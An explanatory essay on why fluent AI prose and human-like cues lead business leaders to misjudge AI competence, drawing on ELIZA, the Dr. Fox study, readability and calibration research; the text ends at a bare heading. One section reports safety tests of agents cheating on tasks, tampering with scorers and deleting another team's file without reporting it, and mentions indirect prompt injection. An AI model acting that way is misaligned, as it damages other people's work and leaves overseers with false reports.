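# Fluent language, anthropomorphism and how business leaders judge AI systems

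## Language models, fluency and the decisions business leaders make about them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it already has. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, as do many of the AI systems that firms now buy for office work. Their writing is fluent, meaning that it is grammatical, coherent and well organised, as if a competent person had written it. Many people who use such a system come to believe that it understands, or that it has a general intelligence, which a conversation cannot show. Executives can act on that impression when they decide which systems to buy and what work to give them, often after seeing little more than some well-written answers.

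### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The invoice is due on the", a good model might give a high probability to "first" and almost none to "giraffe". The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds. Each round computes P(next token | all tokens so far), and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these terms for the tokens in it.

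The probabilities come from training. Developers take an enormous collection of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, so that the token that came next in each passage gets a higher probability. Grammar is among the most regular features of such text, and models learn it early. A model will also continue a proof, a contract or a bug report better if its internal numbers encode something about mathematics, law or software. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a correct description of the procedure, but business leaders can infer very little from it about what the procedure can achieve.

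At this stage the model continues text of any kind, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers then train it to respond like an assistant, using example conversations in which a helpful assistant answers. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Where a computer can check the result, as with code that must pass a test, training also reinforces whatever led to success. Developers usually also put instructions before each conversation, which the user doesn't see and which can give the model a name and a tone. The "I" in "I'd be happy to help" results from these choices. Developers could have trained the same model to report its results in the third person, with no obvious loss in its ability to do arithmetic.

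Many current products also write out intermediate working before they answer, and they search for documents, run code and operate other software. The industry uses the word "agent" for a system that carries out a chain of such steps with little human input. In December 2026 the best models, running as agents, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are wary of describing machines in mental terms, though they too allow for "genuine capacities for autonomous action". A buyer would be badly wrong to assume that fluent systems lack real ability. But every system has a capability profile, a pattern of tasks it does well and badly, which may differ from a human's. Systems write well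 across nearly all of these tasks, so good prose is a poor guide to how well a system will do a particular firm's work.

### Four meanings of "intelligent"

Someone who calls a system intelligent may mean that it writes well, does a particular job well, could do most jobs well, or is aware, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A reader can judge fluency from the text alone. Competence at a task is how often a system gets the right result under stated conditions, such as booking an invoice to the right account or finding the clause that voids a warranty. To measure it, someone has to compare many outputs with the right answers. Linguists draw a related distinction between formal competence, which is command of a language's rules, and functional competence, which is the use of language to get things done in the world. General ability means doing well across a wide range of tasks,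 including unfamiliar ones, so ten successes at the same kind of task are weak evidence for it. Conscious experience means that there is something it is like to be the system, and good office work has no obvious bearing on whether a system has it.

Fluency and other abilities do not always occur together. A chess program can beat any human player without producing a sentence. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that generated its replies by very simple means, could keep up a conversation and do almost nothing else. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates how probable consciousness is in various systems under competing views of what consciousness requires. It included ELIZA to check whether those views would favour anything that behaves in a minimally human-like way. The probability that ELIZA was conscious started at one in six and fell sharply under every view, to 0.03 at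 most.

### Anthropomorphism and the case of ELIZA

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as understanding, intention or feeling, to something that is not human. Freire and colleagues distinguish this attribution, which an observer makes, from the design choices that encourage it. Human-like cues are features of presentation that invite the attribution, such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or a job title. Mind attribution is the attribution of mental capacities in particular. Psychologists often sort these capacities into agency, which covers planning, self-control and communication, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. A manager can be quite sure that software feels nothing and still overrate its ability to plan. Not every attribution is an error, because some systems have some of the capacities that people attribute to them.

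The standard example is ELIZA, a program written in the mid-1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared its method to that of a foreigner with little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only "I am", and replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" A program can produce this reply without using the meaning of the words. It needs only a template that matches "I am" and sets the remaining words aside, and a rule that puts those words after "How long have you been". ELIZA stored many such templates and rules under keywords, and scanned each typed sentence for a keyword to determine which to apply.

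Some keywords outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" could outrank "I", because people who talk about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program could then print "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about fifty keywords.

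The best-known script for Weizenbaum's ELIZA program, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely reflects the patient's words back. When a therapist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist is ignorant of boats. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) draws on a later interview to explain that Weizenbaum needed a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion.

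Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, added a now well-known anecdote about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, quote a 1972 interview in which Weizenbaum recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, as "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for clinical use. The program that impressed them relied on a few dozen keywords.

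Weizenbaum argued that the users supplied the understanding themselves. They credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning for as long as they could reconcile its replies with that belief. An odd reply could even raise a user's opinion of the program if the user found a clever reason for it. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, rather than to keep a conversation going. He also saw a danger outside the laboratory, where people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. Whoever was responsible for such a decision had to judge how far to believe the output, much as ELIZA's users did.

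Weizenbaum's remedy was to have programs expose their misunderstandings, which DOCTOR had concealed. A later version of ELIZA could do calculations, and when a user asked for the area of a ball, it first checked what kind of object a ball was. It printed a number only after the user had rejected "circle" and accepted "sphere". By 1976 he was more alarmed. In a passage that Berry and Ciston reproduce, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

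Later writers named the pattern the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. The evidence from ELIZA itself is weaker than its fame suggests, and one widely read encyclopedia now introduces the effect as a "claimed" tendency. Berry and Ciston compared the published sample conversation with a March 1965 version in the MIT archives and found different wording and signs of hand editing. They suspect that the unnamed women in Weizenbaum's accounts may be composites, but they accept that his secretary did use the program. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of her name. Weizenbaum's story about her also changed. In the 1967 paper she asked to try the program, but in a recording broadcast on the podcast 99% Invisible, he says that he called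 her in and sat her down at the keyboard.

The history blog post *Eliza, Part 1* (2011) objects to Weizenbaum's description of his sample ELIZA conversation as "typical", because any session of some length contains breakdowns at least as often as apt replies. Weizenbaum also recorded that newcomers were told to imagine a personal problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave the role, and that the replies quickly got worse when they did leave it. Some of the users' apparent credulity may therefore have been cooperation. The secretary's request is ambiguous as well, since she may have wanted privacy for what she was typing without believing that anything understood it. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam similarly complained that he had seen stupidity where there was a human need. The ELIZA stories establish that a very simple program can draw such reactions from some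 people who know what it is, but neither paper reports how many users reacted in which way, so it is unclear how common the reactions are.

Language models change the problem because the impression of talking to someone is harder to break. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Freire and colleagues discuss, hold that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that lasting longer doesn't make the impression correct, and that better performance could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) goes further, arguing that ChatGPT "seems designed to facilitate" the effect, since the plain meaning of what it writes about itself can mislead users about how it works and what it can do. A sceptic who dismissed ELIZA as a parlour trick in 1966 was about right, but dismissing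 a modern model the same way would overlook a great deal of real competence. It would also be no better than enthusiasm at identifying which tasks are beyond the model's competence.

### The decisions at stake

For an organisation, a judgement about an AI system turns into a handful of practical decisions:

- whether to buy a system at all, or to wait, or to keep the present arrangement;
- which system to buy, from which supplier;
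- which work to give it, and which to keep with people or with older software;
- how many staff to keep, hire or retrain once it is in use;
- who supervises its output, with how much time and with what authority to overrule it.

An error in one of these decisions tends to spread to the others. A director who overrates a system's general ability will give it too wide a range of work, and may then cut the experienced staff who could have caught its mistakes. Underrating a system means that people go on doing work slowly and expensively when a machine could do it well.

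In a small firm, the owner may make all these decisions alone. In a large one, the board and chief executive usually set the budget and goals, and department heads choose the work the system will do. Technical, legal and purchasing staff vet the supplier, and line managers supervise the system once it is in use. More senior people tend to see less of the work itself. Top executives typically see a demonstration on a task the supplier chose, read a summary of a trial, and have their own experience of using a chatbot for emails and briefing notes.

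Suppose an insurer tries out a system that drafts 400 letters a day to customers about their claims, and one letter in twenty, or about 20 a day, misapplies an exclusion in the policy. A director who picks three letters at random has an 86 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of picking three correct ones. A faulty letter will be as courteous and well organised as the rest, so the director will notice the fault only by checking the exclusion in the policy against the claim.

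## Why fluent speech is taken as a sign of intelligence

People can't observe one another's intelligence directly, so they rely on signs that are easy to observe, such as speech and writing. Inferring a person's competence from good prose often works, because people tend to learn a subject and its language together. A claims clerk who can explain a policy exclusion in a clear, courteous letter, for example, has usually read the policy. But experiments show that these signs can mislead even when people judge other people, since the same content can make its author seem more or less intelligent depending on how it is delivered.

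### Voice and delivery

Schroeder and Epley (2015) filmed 18 business students at the University of Chicago, each making a short pitch to the employer they most wanted to work for. Then 162 visitors to a Chicago science museum played the employer, each judging one student. Some watched the video, some heard only the sound, and some read a transcript without most of the filler words. They rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the student seemed on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 was an average candidate for an MBA-level job. On average, listeners rated the students above that level (0.91) and readers rated them below it (−0.70), though the pitches were the same. Listeners also said they were more likely to hire the student (4.34 out of 10, against 3.06 for readers). The average rating from those who watched the video, 1.09, was not significantly higher than the listeners'.

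Transcribed speech often reads badly, which might have explained the result. Schroeder and Epley repeated the experiment with 218 more visitors, some of whom read a pitch that the student had written. The written pitches did no better than the transcripts (0.31 and 0.35), and the recordings again scored higher, at 1.12. Four actors then read the written pitches aloud. Listeners rated the candidates' intellect at about 2.3, compared with 1.37 among people who read the same text. Having people with no stage training read aloud produced a similar gain. A voice could thus raise people's opinion of a candidate's mind even when it belonged to someone who had no part in composing the pitch.

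Professional experience did not appear to reduce the effect. Schroeder and Epley also tested 39 recruiters from Fortune 500 companies whose job included hiring from this business school. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who heard a pitch rated the candidate's intellect at 5.63, and those who read it at 3.65. Their interest in hiring the candidate also differed by almost two points. The gap was larger than among the museum visitors, but its size is uncertain because the study used so few recruiters and only three pitches. The recruiters did not see any video, so the finding that pictures add nothing comes only from the museum visitors.

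These experiments varied voice but not fluency, since both groups received the same words. Intonation is the most likely cause of the difference in judgments. In related work by the same two psychologists, actors who read a speech with little feeling sounded monotonous, and listeners thought the speaker less thoughtful. Nobody measured the students' ability, so it is unclear whether listeners or readers judged it more accurately. But the medium clearly affected the judgments, which the students had not expected. A separate group of 40 job seekers even predicted that employers would prefer their written pitches.

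In a famous 1973 study, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether delivery, which includes more than the voice, could make up for a lecture's lack of content. According to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), they hypothesised that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if its content was meaningless. An actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative was introduced as "Dr. Fox", with an impressive but fictitious biography (Armstrong, 1980). He spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing, using double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The programme allowed another half-hour for discussion. The 55 people who attended over three occasions included psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and educators. They found the lecture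 clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

People have drawn more from this study than it can support. Dr. Fox had looks, credentials, humour and an authoritative manner, so the result can't show which of them impressed the audience. The listeners may also have enjoyed the hour without believing it had taught them much. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that an expressive speaker had led students to believe they had learned something significant.

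Lively delivery can also help audiences learn. When Coats and Smidchens had lecturers give the same script with more or less gesture, inflection and animation, audiences learned more from the livelier version. A student who prefers the lively lecturer may therefore be right that the lecture is better, but that doesn't mean the lecturer knows the subject. An audience of professionals had time to question Dr. Fox and still failed to discover that he knew no game theory.

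### Ease of reading

Complicated wording by itself makes a writer seem less intelligent, though many writers expect the opposite. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86 per cent admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, or every third such word in a milder version.

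Seventy-one students each read one excerpt from an application essay and decided whether to admit the applicant, on a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the versions with some longer words substituted averaged −0.17, and those with the most substitutions averaged −2.1. The longer words did not help weak or strong essays.

A thesaurus applied by rote also produces clumsy sentences, so the students may have marked down bad writing rather than long words. To check this, Oppenheimer took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and mechanically swapped them for shorter ones. If rote substitution were the problem, readers should have rated the altered version's author as less intelligent. Instead, they rated its author as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale against 4.26 for the original.

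Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Fluency in the ordinary sense is a quality of the writing, so well-written prose in an illegible typeface is fluent but has low processing fluency. Readers notice whether a text feels easy or hard but are poor at telling why, and the feeling affects whatever they are judging. Earlier experiments had linked ease of processing to liking and to higher ratings of a statement's truth and a name's fame. In one of Oppenheimer's experiments, a hard-to-read font alone lowered readers' opinion of the author's intelligence.

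The evidence for this explanation is decent but uneven. In the admissions experiment, the correlation between long words and rejection fell from 0.24 to 0.14 once Oppenheimer controlled for how difficult each reader found the text, and a statistical test supported difficulty as part of the cause. In another experiment, students read the same paragraph of Descartes in a simpler or a more complex English translation, and the corresponding analysis was not statistically significant. The simpler translation raised the author's rated intelligence by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was less than the 1.6 to 1.8 points gained when students were told that the author was Descartes rather than an anonymous writer.

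Ease can even point the wrong way. Oppenheimer cites Pennebaker and King, who found that students who used more long words in their assignments tended to have better exam grades. A reader who goes by ease can therefore penalise a habit that, on average, accompanies knowledge. Current language models nearly all produce text that is easy to read, so a manager who goes by ease will think well of nearly all of them, whether their answers are right or wrong. (The length and tone of an answer have further effects.)

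People who know about the bias may overcorrect for it. When Oppenheimer's readers could see an obvious and irrelevant reason why a text was hard to read, they tried to allow for it, and their judgements erred in the opposite direction. He tested this only with difficult texts, but a manager who has just learned to distrust fluent machine prose could plausibly overcorrect too, and underrate a good system because it writes well.

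### How far fluency should change a buyer's mind

A sign should change a belief only to the extent that it turns up more often when the belief is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule expresses this as a multiplication of odds:

odds of competence after seeing fluent language = odds before × P(fluent | competent) ÷ P(fluent | incompetent)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. "Competent" has to mean competent at a stated job, such as settling warranty claims.

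Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people who are competent at a job speak fluently about it, and so do 30 per cent of those who are incompetent. Out of 200 applicants, half of them competent, 90 competent and 30 incompetent applicants would speak fluently, so a fluent applicant has a 75 per cent chance of being competent (90 out of 120). In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3, so an employer who gave an applicant even odds of being competent should move to 3 to 1 after a fluent interview.

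For language models, suppose that 99 per cent of the systems that are competent at the job write fluently, and so do 97 per cent of those that are not. The ratio of these two rates falls to 1.02. If half of 200 systems are again competent, 99 competent and 97 incompetent ones write fluently, so a fluent system has a 50.5 per cent chance of being competent. A buyer who applies the ratio of 3, learned from a lifetime of judging people, will be 75 per cent confident that the system is competent, when its fluency justifies raising that confidence only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

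The calculation gives no reason to think less of the system. If a trial on old claims has given the buyer good grounds for 80 per cent confidence, fluent answers should raise it to 80.3 per cent, whereas using the ratio for humans would wrongly raise it to 92 per cent. On these figures, only 4 of the 200 systems write badly, and only one of those 4 is competent. Clumsy writing would therefore be more informative than fluent writing, but a buyer will rarely see it.

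Repetition makes the error worse. Someone who reads three fluent answers and multiplies the odds by 3 each time arrives at odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96 per cent. This would be a mistake even with a human applicant, because someone who speaks well once will probably speak well again, so the later answers add little new information about competence.

The true ratio depends on the job. Good prose is much of what a buyer wants from a system that drafts condolence letters, so reading a few drafts is a sensible test. When the system decides whether an exclusion applies to an insurance claim, good prose is almost no evidence of whether the decision is right. The ratio covers only fluency, and the content of an answer can be much stronger evidence if someone checks it.

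### Command of language and command of a task

The history of the technology gives some support to the assumption that good and bad systems write almost equally well. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) compare how successive programs continued the words "The meaning of life is". A simple statistical model trained on *Moby-Dick* and a neural network from the mid-2010s both produced gibberish. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that were hard to make sense of. Its successors, GPT-3 and GPT-4, produced text coherent enough to pass for a person's. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that command of grammar emerges in models of about GPT-2's size and then levels off near the human standard. Once every serious product has reached that level, grammar no longer helps distinguish good products from bad ones.

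Mahowald and colleagues call this command formal linguistic competence. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" the verb agrees with "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer. Functional linguistic competence, the use of language to get things done, draws on abilities that are not specific to language, which they group into reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people. A letter can be formally perfect and still misapply an exclusion, which is an error of knowledge or reasoning.

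The distinction comes from research on the human brain. Scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. The same areas respond little, if at all, when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. After a stroke, some patients with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to speak or understand speech, yet can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. If thinking depended on the brain's language areas, these patients should have lost those abilities too.

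Aphasia, however, shows that thought can survive without language, while a buyer of AI systems worries about fluent language without the relevant thought. The patients make it more believable that the two can separate, but they are not examples of what worries the buyer. The brain research also has critics. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) mentions Murphy and Woolnough, who object that the research relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, and Forkel and Hagoort, who question whether formal and functional language use should be separated at all. The line can be blurred for word meaning, since knowing which words fit which slot in a sentence counts as formal, while general knowledge about the things they name counts as functional.

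Hanna and colleagues tested whether the separation holds inside language models. They chose five formal and five functional tasks and searched five models for the circuit behind each task. A circuit is a part of the model's network, generally 5 per cent of it or less, that can do the task when the researchers disable or scramble the rest. In a typical formal task, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The researchers find the connections that matter by comparing this with "The key on the cabinet", which needs a singular verb.

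The answer was mixed. Circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with circuits for functional tasks, as expected from the brain research. But the formal circuits also shared few connections with each other, so the models had no single language network like the one neuroscientists describe. Hanna and colleagues then tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type.

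This result matters little to a buyer, because two skills can rely on the same mechanisms and still differ in quality. For example, someone can have a good command of English and be bad at addition.

Mahowald and colleagues use the name "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy for the mistaken assumption that long, coherent text must come from rich knowledge and reasoning. They also describe a second fallacy, "bad at thought -> bad at language", and attribute it to critics who see a model fail at common sense and conclude that we can learn nothing about language from it. The two beliefs are logically equivalent, because if good language guarantees good thought, then poor thought must mean poor language.

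In companies, the opposite mistake is usually cruder. A manager sees a system get an easy question wrong, decides that its good answers were empty talk too, and refuses to use it for any serious work. The manager has as little evidence for this as the enthusiast has for the opposite view. Such judgments also become outdated as models improve. In April 2024 Mahowald and colleagues called the models' functional competence patchy. By 2025 Hanna and colleagues noted that intensive further training had markedly improved reasoning, and the programming jobs and mathematical proofs of 2026 are well beyond what models could do in 2024. Fluency came early, as a by-product of predicting text, whereas many other skills came from training aimed at them. Two systems that write similarly may therefore have had very different training for the work a firm has in mind.

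### Differences that the prose does not reveal

Safety tests published in December 2026 show how large such differences can be. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for 20 models, the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the worst results, which were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

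Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent assigned to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A manager who saw only that the space was free would have considered the job a success.

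Gray Swan did not measure how well the models write, so its figures cannot be used to tell whether better writers cheat more or less. Assuming all 20 write fluently, which is a safe assumption for models of this generation, a buyer who chose among them by reading their answers could end up with an agent that almost never cheats or one that cheats more than half the time. Knowing the supplier would not be enough to predict this either, since three of the models just mentioned, with rates from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, come from Google.

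Small gaps in the ranking deserve little weight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a margin of error that Faisal puts at 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to sampling error. A good result on cheating also doesn't carry over to every other risk. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Google's newest models were among the strongest in that test. A firm whose agents read email from strangers might sensibly rank the suppliers differently from one whose agents only tidy up its own files.

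### Descartes, Turing and conversation as a test

René Descartes argued in his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637 that conversation is an excellent test of a mind. He thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could never arrange words in varied ways to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also thought a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but that its failures at other things would reveal that it did not act from understanding.

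In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed using conversation to test machine intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Mahowald and colleagues write that the test uses language "as an interface to cognition". The interrogator can ask about poetry, chess or arithmetic, and on this view a machine that responds convincingly on all of them must have some intelligence behind its words.

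Much of Descartes's argument is right. Open-ended questioning is demanding because the questioner picks the subject, can change it without warning and can make each question depend on the last answer, so no stock of prepared replies would be enough. Today's language models do what he thought no machine could do, across a very wide range of subjects, and that is real evidence of broad ability. His remark about uneven performance has held up better, since the models excel at some tasks and fail at others that look no harder. But a buyer can plan around those failures without deciding whether the models understand anything.

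Turing's test depends on the questioner, and it is much weaker when nobody checks the answers. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. An interrogator who doesn't do the addition learns only that the respondent can produce a plausible number. ELIZA did well with people who told it their troubles and never tested how much it understood. Dr. Fox's audiences did not expose him, even though they had half an hour for discussion each time.

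A searching question is one that a competent system will probably get right, an incompetent one will probably get wrong, and the questioner can check. An insurer might describe a pipe that leaked for three weeks while the owner was abroad, and ask whether the policy's exclusion for gradual damage applies. It could then change one fact, so that the owner was at home and had noticed the damp, and see whether the answer changes as the policy requires. Suppose 85 per cent of competent systems and 25 per cent of incompetent ones pass. The likelihood ratio is then 3.4, and a pass raises the probability that a system is competent from 50 to 77 per cent. Nearly all systems, competent or not, would produce a fluent paragraph if asked to describe their approach to customer care, so the answer would barely change the odds.

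Even probing questions test only what a system says when asked. Gray Swan's runs concerned what agents did during a task, and a system that can correctly explain why nobody should delete another team's files may still delete them when it is short of space. Answers to insurance questions are also evidence only of how a system handles insurance questions, but people tend to assume from one success that it can do tasks they have not tried.

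## What raises confidence in an answer without making it more accurate

A buyer who asks a probing question can check the answer against the policy, but in daily use people often just read an answer and decide how much to believe it. The answer's length, tone, layout and any attached explanation can affect that decision whether or not the answer is right. Researchers have varied these features one at a time and usually recorded whether the answers were correct.

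### Calibration and discrimination

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to each estimate the probability that 40 individual AI answers were right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants saw the question, the answer and usually an explanation.

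The researchers also extracted a probability from the model, but never showed it to participants. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often the answers are right. Suppose a manager rates ten answers. She is 90 per cent confident in five of them, of which three are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other five, of which two are right. Her confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and 20 points too high in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

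(5/10 × |0.90 − 0.60|) + (5/10 × |0.60 − 0.40|) = 0.25

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The manager's five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 9 pairs, the same rating in 12 and the lower one in 4, so her AUC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25, or 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If she had given every answer a rating of 50 per cent, her calibration would have been perfect, since half were right, but she could not have used the ratings to decide which answers to check.

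The real participants did about as well as this manager. When they read GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, their calibration error was 0.26 and their discrimination 0.59. The model's own probabilities scored 0.10 and 0.75. On the trivia questions, people's calibration error (0.17) was close to the model's (0.14), but their discrimination was again far worse (0.59 against 0.78). When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, Steyvers told his university, UC Irvine (2025), that there was "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

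Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted examples at every level of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. The trivia model answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment. Today's models would also answer more of the experiment's questions correctly. Neither point explains why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

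Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the models' answers about it. But few of them were experts, and a claims specialist reading answers about insurance might do better. Overconfidence in a system can also make people work less. In the mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), people who overrate a system cut their own effort so much that a more capable system can make the joint result worse.

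### Length

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation but kept the answer the same. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest replies were about nine words long and gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Participants' confidence rose with each increase in length. Going from nine words to 34 added a reason, which might have justified some of the rise, but going from 34 to 115 mostly added words. Discrimination, or how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, so the extra text did not help them spot errors. A long answer may still be more useful to someone who looks up the facts, since it contains more claims to check.

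Readers may also rate an answer lower for being short than for being false. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When Wu and Aji had each quality scored separately, the language models judged factual accuracy much better, but the crowd workers' judgements did not improve significantly.

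### Assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary how assertive a model's answers were. One called for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowd workers then marked errors in product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides from five models. The researchers told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, and checked 300 of the answers themselves.

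| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing and spread their 300 checks over five styles of answer, so the exact rates are uncertain. But it would take a lot of bias to produce an elevenfold difference in the assertive group.

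Such ratings also influence how models write, because developers train models on people's preferences. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated (0.68), so training for quality could easily increase assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues found some early evidence of this in Meta's Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models that people rated equally good. The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the cause.

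### Explanations

Readers can use an explanation to find the fault in an answer, but they often miss it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral situation, described in a picture and a short text, along with an AI's judgement of it and a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had damaged others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

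Readers reported an error in 69 per cent of the explanations with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They reported one in 16 per cent of the sound explanations. Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as readers of a sound explanation did (3.1 and 3.2 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed an error rated their trust at 2.0. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered explanations from six models.

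The same could happen with an insurance claim. An explanation might correctly quote the exclusion for gradual damage but leave out the clause that waives it when the owner could not have known about the leak. Every sentence would be true, and a reader could find the error only by checking the policy.

Park and colleagues also changed the tone of the explanations by swapping words. With phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 per cent of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for neutral wording and 50.4 per cent for hedged wording. These figures include the sound explanations, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Tone barely changed how much readers trusted the system, whereas it had a large effect on confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The likely reason for the difference is that people already have opinions on moral questions. Trust was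 strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), so executives who ask a system to assess a plan they already like may trust the answer more if it favours the plan.

A second model can check the explanation, but it misses similar flaws. The six models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers found between 30 and 68 per cent of the missing steps. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90 per cent, but the checker then flagged about half of the sound explanations as well.

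### Formatting and public rankings

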